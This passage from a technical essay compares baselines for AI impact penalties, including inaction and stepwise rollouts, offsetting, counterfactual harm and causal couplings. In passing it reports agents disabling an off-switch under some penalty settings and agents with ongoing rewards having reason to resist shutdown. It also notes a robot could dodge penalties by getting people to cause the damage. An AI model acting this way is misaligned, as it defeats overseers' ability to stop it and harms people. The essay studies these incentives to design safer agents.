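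The baseline alone doesn't determine what an agent does. Krakovna and colleagues also ran the off-switch test. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if their RR or AU penalty counted only losses, and left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. With the starting-state baseline, agents left it alone under every version of the penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. But Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent left it alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1.

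### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline passed both Sushi and Vase, but neither environment tests for a weakness of this baseline. An agent that has already been penalized for a delayed effect has no reason to prevent it, as the earlier example of the open front door showed.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 20 for driving down a straight road on which a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car is moving, a no-op keeps it rolling. Let the penalty for hitting the pedestrian be 5, and ignore all other effects. When the agent accelerates, the car rolls through the light in the rollout, so the agent receives the penalty of 5 immediately. By the time the car reaches the light, the collision is the default, so driving on adds no further penalty. Braking adds none either if the penalty counts only losses, but if it also counts gains, the agent may be penalized up to another 5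 for saving the pedestrian. With the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent does better to brake.

An agent penalized once for each effect has no reason to undo it later, but an agent penalized for as long as an effect lasts has a reason to undo everything, including the result of its task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore changed their recommendation in the future-task paper, where they advise applying the baseline policy from the beginning of the episode.

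That brings offsetting back, but not all offsetting is bad. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans say that an agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, such as an open door, but not the consequences of completing the task, such as an unbroken vase. A program could tell these apart if it had a causal graph of the environment and the task had a distinct goal state, because the task's consequences are whatever lies downstream of the goal. But many tasks have no distinct goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle them.

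The task reward can also do some of this work. Suppose the agent pays 2 per step while the vase is off the belt. A single payment of 50 for the rescue gives it no reason to leave the vase there, but a reward of 3 for every step with the vase safe does, since 3 − 2 is more than 0. Lindner and colleagues attribute this solution to the future-task paper and raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the completed task.
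- Some tasks earn rewards throughout an episode and are never simply complete.
- An agent that keeps earning after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

The first objection, as stated, seems to me too strong for cases like the vase, where the designer only needs the reward to exceed the penalty for the rescue itself.

A reward of 3 per step outweighs the penalty of 2 for the rescue, but not a further penalty of 5 per step for other damage.

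If rewards are rare, a designer could instead restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. After the rescue, the baseline would contain a safe vase, so the agent would have nothing to offset. The agent would still be penalized for the open door, because it earns no reward between opening the door and reaching the store. But restarting the baseline removes the penalty for damage that has not yet happened, so the penalty must include an inaction rollout at each restart.

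Naiff and Goel consider how long ago an effect occurred. If the agent plans several steps together and compares the whole plan with inaction over the same period, it has a reason to undo effects from that period but not earlier ones. They think this may be a reasonable compromise. We often want the agent to undo a recent effect, such as by closing a door it opened, but undoing a change from long ago can cause severe harm because other people may have made decisions that rely on it.

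With rollouts, the designer also has to specify what the agent does after the action being evaluated. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the rollout assumes the agent does nothing, an agent that jumps can't prepare to land, so it is penalized for a fall that would never happen. They suggest letting the rollout follow the agent's current policy instead. The penalty for an action then changes whenever the policy does, even if the action and its immediate result stay the same.

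### Is any default natural?

The disagreement about driving is partly about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, and that doing nothing is often unsafe for an agent in continuous control of something. The inaction baseline isn't always safe either, because a person may hand over the controls when the car is already moving. In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. They use it to filter out events that the agent doesn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them.

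This purpose makes sense for the sushi, which the person would eat anyway, but it fits the car less well. If the agent lets go of the wheel and the car crashes, most people would say the agent caused the crash. Whether an omission counts as doing nothing seems to depend on the agent's role, even when the physical facts are the same. A stranger who doesn't give you a set of golf clubs has done nothing to you, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs you have already paid for has harmed you.

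One remedy is to replace the no-op with a sensible default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is hard to define such a default without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that experts could design a safe policy by hand, but that this takes time and isn't always feasible. The agent would also avoid any penalty for side effects that the default policy would have caused, such as splashing a cyclist while keeping to the lane.

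To measure another driver's impact on you, a stepwise baseline compares what happens with what would happen if that driver suddenly stopped doing anything, as if asleep at the wheel. That would cause a crash and a long traffic jam. By this measure, every driver who stays awake has an enormous effect on your journey, though no one would describe ordinary traffic that way.

One reply is to use the inaction baseline, in which the other driver never left the garage. But a person's life has no starting point for the comparison as obvious as the start of a reinforcement learning episode. And if we apply this baseline to all the other drivers together, the road is empty, so ordinary traffic counts as having a large impact on you because it keeps you from driving at 120 miles per hour.

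Another reply is to compare what the driver did with what people expected. Normal driving then has almost no impact, and falling asleep has a large one. In simpler cases, this gives the same result as the stepwise baseline. For example, if one passenger on a crowded bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet, you expected neither, so each passenger's impact is the harm they did.

A baseline of expected behavior still requires a counterfactual, because we have to work out what would have happened if the driver had acted as expected. Expectations also vary between people, and one person can be surprised by an action while knowing it was predictable. A worse problem is that if everybody expects a clumsy robot to break vases, it can break them without penalty. Expectations may therefore be better for explaining what people call "impact" than for restraining an agent.

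### When the agent is part of the world

So far, we have assumed that we can replace the agent's action while leaving everything else unchanged. But a real agent is a physical part of its environment, and its action has causes there. Supposing that the agent acted differently may therefore imply that those causes were different too.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a test for when this is harmless. He represents a possible world as a combination of independent background facts. The history of an event is the smallest set of those facts that determines whether it happens. An event is counterfactable if, once we know that it happened, learning its history tells us nothing more about anything we care about.

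"The robot stood still" can fail this test. Suppose a robot stands still if the power fails, which has a chance of 0.01, or if a visitor is present, which has an independent chance of 0.1. A lamp runs on the same power. If we care about the lamp and the visitor, it matters why the robot stood still. In the actual world, the power was on, nobody came, and the robot moved. At least three suppositions would have kept it still:

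| Why the robot stands still | Lamp | Visitor |
|---|---|---|
| The power fails | Off | Absent |
| It sees a visitor | On | Present |
| It would stand still whatever happened | On | Absent |

For Garrabrant, "the robot stood still" covers several more specific events and omits details we need. To get a definite counterfactual, we first have to choose a more specific event that passes the test. That event shouldn't depend on background facts beyond those that settled the original one.

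Conditioning, the evidential way of choosing, picks at random among the complete explanations, in proportion to their probability given that the robot stood still. The robot stands still with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109. Given that it does, the visitor is present with probability 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92, and the lamp is off with probability 0.01/0.109, or about 0.09. Intervening, the causal way, adds a background fact for how the robot responds to each situation, and supposes that its response is always to stand still. The lamp then stays on and nobody visits. If visitors sometimes break vases, an impact penalty will differ greatly between the two baselines.

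When the agent's options already pass the test, both methods give the same probabilities for everything we care about. This helps explain why the wire in the unstable gas is so useful. Once someone has pressed the switch, only the gas determines whether the signal fails, and the details of the gas don't matter to anyone. Garrabrant thinks both methods choose badly in other cases, and that choosing better would require looking at how the agent reaches its decision.

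Few real events are as isolated as a disturbance in a gas. Suppose there had been a snowstorm in Vermont last night. The storm's history includes the previous day's weather, which didn't lead to a storm, and the causes of that weather reach back across almost the whole planet. We can take some of the past as settled, or use a coarser model in which histories are shorter. Being counterfactable can also be a matter of degree. But the designer then has to decide what to take as settled and how coarse the model should be.

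The laws of physics don't determine which change to an agent counts as making it do nothing. To work out what would have happened if it had rained, we could replace a region of clear sky with a rain cloud and apply the laws of physics from there, but people would see a cloud appear from nowhere, which isn't what we mean by "if it had rained". Similarly, we could change the signal to a robot's motor and leave its memory alone. The robot would then stand still with a record of having decided to move, and it might spend the next step checking for a fault. If we change the decision instead, we also have to change whatever led to it.

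What counts as doing nothing matters most when several agents share a program. Suppose 100 robots with the same program face identical rooms, and each breaks a vase. If one robot alone had stood still, one more vase would be whole, but if the program had chosen the no-op, 100 more would be. A penalty that counts broken vases could therefore penalize each robot for 1 vase or for 100. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to the others, but describe this as a patch rather than a principled solution.

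People's responses raise the same issue. If a robot moves a vase to a low shelf and a child knocks it over, the designer has to decide whether the child in the baseline behaves as the actual child did or responds to a vase that never moved. The designer must also decide whether the breakage counts as the robot's effect. Counting it gives the robot a reason to stop people from reacting to its actions, while not counting it lets the robot avoid a penalty by getting people to do the damage.

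## What can a designer do when the baseline is not unique?

Even after the designer has settled what counts as doing nothing, the transition probabilities may still allow several baselines. The designer can choose one causal model, average over the candidate models, assume the worst case, let the agent act only when the models agree, or use a penalty that requires only expected values. These options can lead to opposite decisions about the same action. No published work appears to compare them for impact penalties, but researchers who study medical harm have faced the same problem.

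### One decision under each response

In the gust example, the vase breaks with probability 1/2 whether the robot acts or waits. The expected relative reachability penalty for acting is 0 if both outcomes share one gust, 1/8 if they are independent, and 1/4 if they are opposed. Suppose acting earns 0.2 more than waiting, β = 1, and waiting carries no penalty.

| Response | Penalty | Net gain from acting | Decision | What fixes the penalty |
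|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the shared gust | 0 | 0.2 | Act | The chosen model |
| Choose independent outcomes | 1/8 | 0.075 | Act | The chosen model |
| Choose the opposed gust | 1/4 | −0.05 | Wait | The chosen model |
| Average the three equally | 1/8 | 0.075 | Act | The weights |
| Assume the worst | 1/4 | −0.05 | Wait | The range of models allowed |
| Act only if all three agree | 0 to 1/4 | −0.05 to 0.2 | Wait, or ask a person | Nothing, since it stays a range |
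| Compare expected values | 0 | 0.2 | Act | The transition probabilities |

If acting earned more than 1/4 extra, the robot would act under every response. The choice of response matters only when acting earns between 0 and 1/4 extra.

### Harm to a particular patient

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rate is 80% either way, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have recovered without it.

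When a patient's utility U depends only on the outcome, the expected harm of an action is

E[max(0, U(y*) − U(y))]

where y is what happens and y* is what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, this is the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have survived without it. It is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

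The figure of 0.1 comes from a causal model in which 20% of patients are allergic to treatment 2, half of all patients would recover untreated, and these two traits are independent. The harm would be 0 if the allergy occurred only in patients who would have died untreated, and 0.2 if it occurred only in patients who would have recovered. Richens and colleagues need a causal model because the survival rates are the same in all three cases, so a trial that gives each patient one treatment cannot distinguish them.

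Relative reachability applies the same formula to each state, with the reachability of that state as the utility and the no-op as the default.

Richens and colleagues define benefit by swapping the two utilities in the formula. They prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so the difference is 0.3 for both. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the absolute value of a difference like this one, so it needs no coupling and gives no penalty for the opposed gust, where harm and benefit cancel.

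### Why outcomes alone are not enough

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that, for any λ above 0, an agent that maximizes expected utility minus λ times expected harm never takes a strictly harmful action.

They then consider "factual" objectives, such as ordinary rewards, which score only the context, the action and the outcome that occurred. They argue that for every factual objective, the environment could change so that maximizing the objective leads to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change. Their theorem assumes that there are a default action and at least two others, and that each action's worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of any other action.

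In a variant of the gust example, the robot can go left or right, and the vase breaks with probability 1/2 either way. In one world, going left breaks the vase exactly when waiting would have, and going right breaks it exactly when waiting would not have. In another world, left and right are swapped. Every outcome has the same probability in both worlds, so a factual objective ranks left and right the same way in both. Whichever action it favors is strictly harmful in one of them.

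The theorem has an exception that matters for impact penalties. An objective that rewards only the default action is factual, but an agent that maximizes it never takes a strictly harmful action, because the default causes no harm compared with itself. The proof excludes this case by restricting the agent's options. Such an objective is of little use to a designer who wants the agent to complete a task.

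To avoid the harmful direction, a harm-averse agent has to know which of the two worlds it is in, and it cannot learn this from any record of outcomes. The guarantee for harm-averse agents assumes that they already have the correct causal model.

With such a model, an agent can behave differently from one that only avoids risk. In another example from the same paper, an AI assistant manages an investment that Alice expects to return $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make an extra trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel and return her original $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never chooses the extra trade. If its aversion to variance is high enough, it cancels the investment, because it counts market swings that would have happened anyway against its own action. An assistant that penalizes harm, compared with leaving the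 investment alone, makes the extra trade when λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is below that. An impact penalty that draws a fresh sample for the baseline has a similar fault to the variance penalty, since it penalizes the agent for chance events that the agent did not influence.

### Choosing one causal model

A single causal model gives a unique penalty and can distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Using one is the best response if the designer knows, for example from a wind gauge, how the outcomes come about. Without that knowledge, the penalty depends on an assumption that the designer can't test with the data.

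The assumption can be easy to miss. Richens and colleagues estimate the harm of different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, from a model fitted to clinical trials, with a zero dose as the default. They find that a dose below the most effective one can reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. Their calculation treats part of each patient's random variation as the same at every dose, so it cancels when they compare doses. If that variation were independent for each dose, the trial data would look the same, but the estimated harm would be larger.

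Reusing the noise also assumes that the variables in the model don't affect it. Park and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic, since a model of supply and demand, for example, will omit some factors that both influence supply and demand and respond to them. The same problem could arise with a household robot. Suppose the noise stands for "whatever brings visitors to the door", including the sound of the robot moving. If we infer the noise from a day when the robot moved, the baseline will include a visitor who came to see what the sound was, even though the robot stands still there.

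Even a complete causal model can leave the choice of baseline open. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from stealing $2. In a second story, a shooter gives a captive a painless death just before a captor would have tortured him to death. Both stories have the same equations, but Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not harm the captive. They get these results by holding the other thief's behavior fixed, which gives a harm of 1, but letting the captor's behavior change, which gives a harm of 0. When a robot breaks a vase that a visitor would otherwise have broken, a designer must likewise choose whether to hold the visitor's behavior fixed.

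### Assuming a correlation

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the coupling an explicit setting. They compare an action a with a reference action a′ in state x, using two measures of harm:

- **Harm rate:** the probability that a leads to a worse outcome than a′ would have, P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)
- **Harm value:** the average loss, counting cases without a loss as 0, E[max(Y(a′) − Y(a), 0) | x]

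If a whole vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, both measures equal the probability that the vase would break if the robot acted and would stay whole if it didn't.

To compute them, Li and colleagues first assume that the state includes everything that influences both the choice of action and what follows. Past data then reveal the distribution of outcomes for each action. They join the two distributions with a copula, a function that turns separate distributions into a joint one. For normally distributed outcomes, the copula needs only a correlation ρ between Y(a) and Y(a′), and the harm rate is

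Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and r′ are the average outcomes of a and a′, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value.

Suppose a raises the average outcome by 1, and both standard deviations are 1. The formulas for the two measures then give:

| Correlation ρ | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
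| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The data can't determine ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible values. For each value, their method subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from every recorded outcome, then trains a policy on the adjusted data. They prove limits on how far this policy falls short of the best one for the penalized objective, and on how much the two differ in harm. The limits tighten with more data only if the estimated harm rate approaches the true one, which it generally won't if ρ is wrong.

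In a simple simulation, a policy trained without the penalty earned 2.304 with an average harm of 0.126. With β = 0.1, the penalized policy earned 2.264 with a harm of 0.070. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced what the policy earned from 1.712 to 0.981 but left the harm at 0.043. The method assumed ρ = 1, which was the correct coupling because both actions shared the same noise in this simulation.

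Li and colleagues also tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, using one of four drug combinations as the reference. For β = 5 and β = 7, the harm rate fell from 0.268 to between 0.065 and 0.113, and the average outcome fell by 13% to 19%. They describe the reduction in harm as about 70%, but it ranges from 58% to 76%. They tried ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1 but no negative values, so they did not test cases like the opposed gust. The reported harm rate of the unpenalized policy is 0.268 for every ρ, although the formula would normally give different rates. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much the choice of ρ matters.

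### Averaging over the candidates

A designer who can't choose a coupling could give each candidate a weight and average the penalties. Fixing the weights makes the penalty unique, but a weighted mixture of couplings is itself a coupling, so averaging still chooses one indirectly. With equal weights on the three gusts, there is a 1/4 probability that the vase breaks if the robot acts but not if it doesn't, the same as when the outcomes are independent.

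Experience won't improve the weights, because trials of one action at a time can't distinguish the couplings. Suppose the designer considers only the shared and opposed gusts. With an advantage of 0.2, the robot acts if the opposed gust's weight is below 0.8 and waits if it is above. Observing more broken vases gives the robot no reason to switch.

### Assuming the worst

The worst-case penalty is the largest expected penalty that any coupling allows. For a single vase, the probability that it breaks only if the robot acts cannot exceed either the probability that it breaks if the robot acts or the probability that it survives if the robot waits. With finitely many states, a designer can find the maximum penalty by linear programming. The maximum is unique even if several couplings reach it.

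Richens and colleagues suggest using such an upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. If an action's gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the upper bound on its harm, the gain also exceeds λ times the true harm.

However, the upper bound on harm is 0.2 for both treatments, since it is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2 in each case. Each treatment raises the survival rate by 0.3, so an agent that uses the bound rejects both when λ is above 1.5, even though treatment 1 harms nobody.

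The problem is worse for impact penalties, because much of the environment has nothing to do with the agent. Suppose 100 vases in other buildings each have a 0.1 chance of breaking today. In the worst case, every vase that breaks would have survived if the robot had stood still, so any movement adds 10 broken vases to the expected damage. The designer can avoid this by requiring everything the action can't affect to be the same in both branches, but needs at least part of a causal model to do so.

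Worst-case penalties can also rank risks backward. In the gust example, acting doesn't change the risk, but the maximum penalty is 0.25. If acting triples the risk from 0.1 to 0.3, the maximum penalty is only 0.15. If each action has an advantage of 0.2, the robot would reject the one that leaves the risk unchanged and take the one that triples it.

Some definitions instead take the worst case over default actions. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a definition of harm that considers every alternative action. Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 is harmful under this definition, because some patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived with treatment 2. In their causal model, this has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. A designer who compared an action with every kind of inaction would similarly penalize the agent for falling short of whichever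 default turned out best.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

A designer could also keep the whole range of penalties and treat a decision as settled only if every candidate supports it. Stalnaker uses supervaluation similarly to handle ties between closest worlds. This can give a unique decision even when the penalty isn't unique. In the gust example, acting is better under every coupling if the advantage is above 1/4, and waiting is better under every coupling if it is below 0. The designer only needs to check the shared and opposed gusts, because the penalty under any other coupling is between those two.

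If the robot has only one alternative to waiting, then waiting whenever the candidates differ on which option is better leads to the same decisions as assuming the worst. With more options, the two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose going left has a net gain of 0.1 under one coupling and 0.3 under another, while going right gains 0.2 under both. A worst-case agent goes right. A robot that waits whenever the candidates differ on the best option would wait, even though waiting is worse than going left or right under both couplings.

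In such cases the designer needs a further rule, such as asking a person. Asking helps only if the person knows something that the model leaves out. The range of possible penalties can show when asking is worthwhile. If acting raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3, the penalty is between 0.1 and 0.15. An advantage of 0.2 is larger than any penalty in that range, so no information about the coupling could change the decision. In the gust example, a reading from a wind gauge could change it.

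### Using only expected values

AUP gives a unique penalty without a coupling, once the designer has fixed its other settings. It suits a designer who cares only about how an action changes the risks. But if survival were the auxiliary reward, AUP would give both treatments the same penalty, because each raises the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8. It would also penalize that improvement, which a harm-averse agent counts as a benefit.

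### From patients to whole environments

Research on medical harm has some advantages that impact penalties lack. A trial often has a control group, so the default is something doctors did and recorded. The outcome is usually one patient's health, so it is fairly clear whose utility to compare. Designers use impact penalties because they can't list everything that matters, so they must rely on substitutes such as reachability or auxiliary rewards.

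Delayed effects are also harder to handle. Richens and colleagues extend their method to a sequence of decisions by subtracting λ times the harm from the reward at each step. They measure harm by comparing the immediate reward with what the default action would have earned at that step. The harm rate that Li and colleagues use also compares only immediate outcomes, so both methods can miss delayed damage, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. A stepwise penalty without inaction rollouts has the same problem. If designers added rollouts, they would also have to choose a coupling for later chance events.
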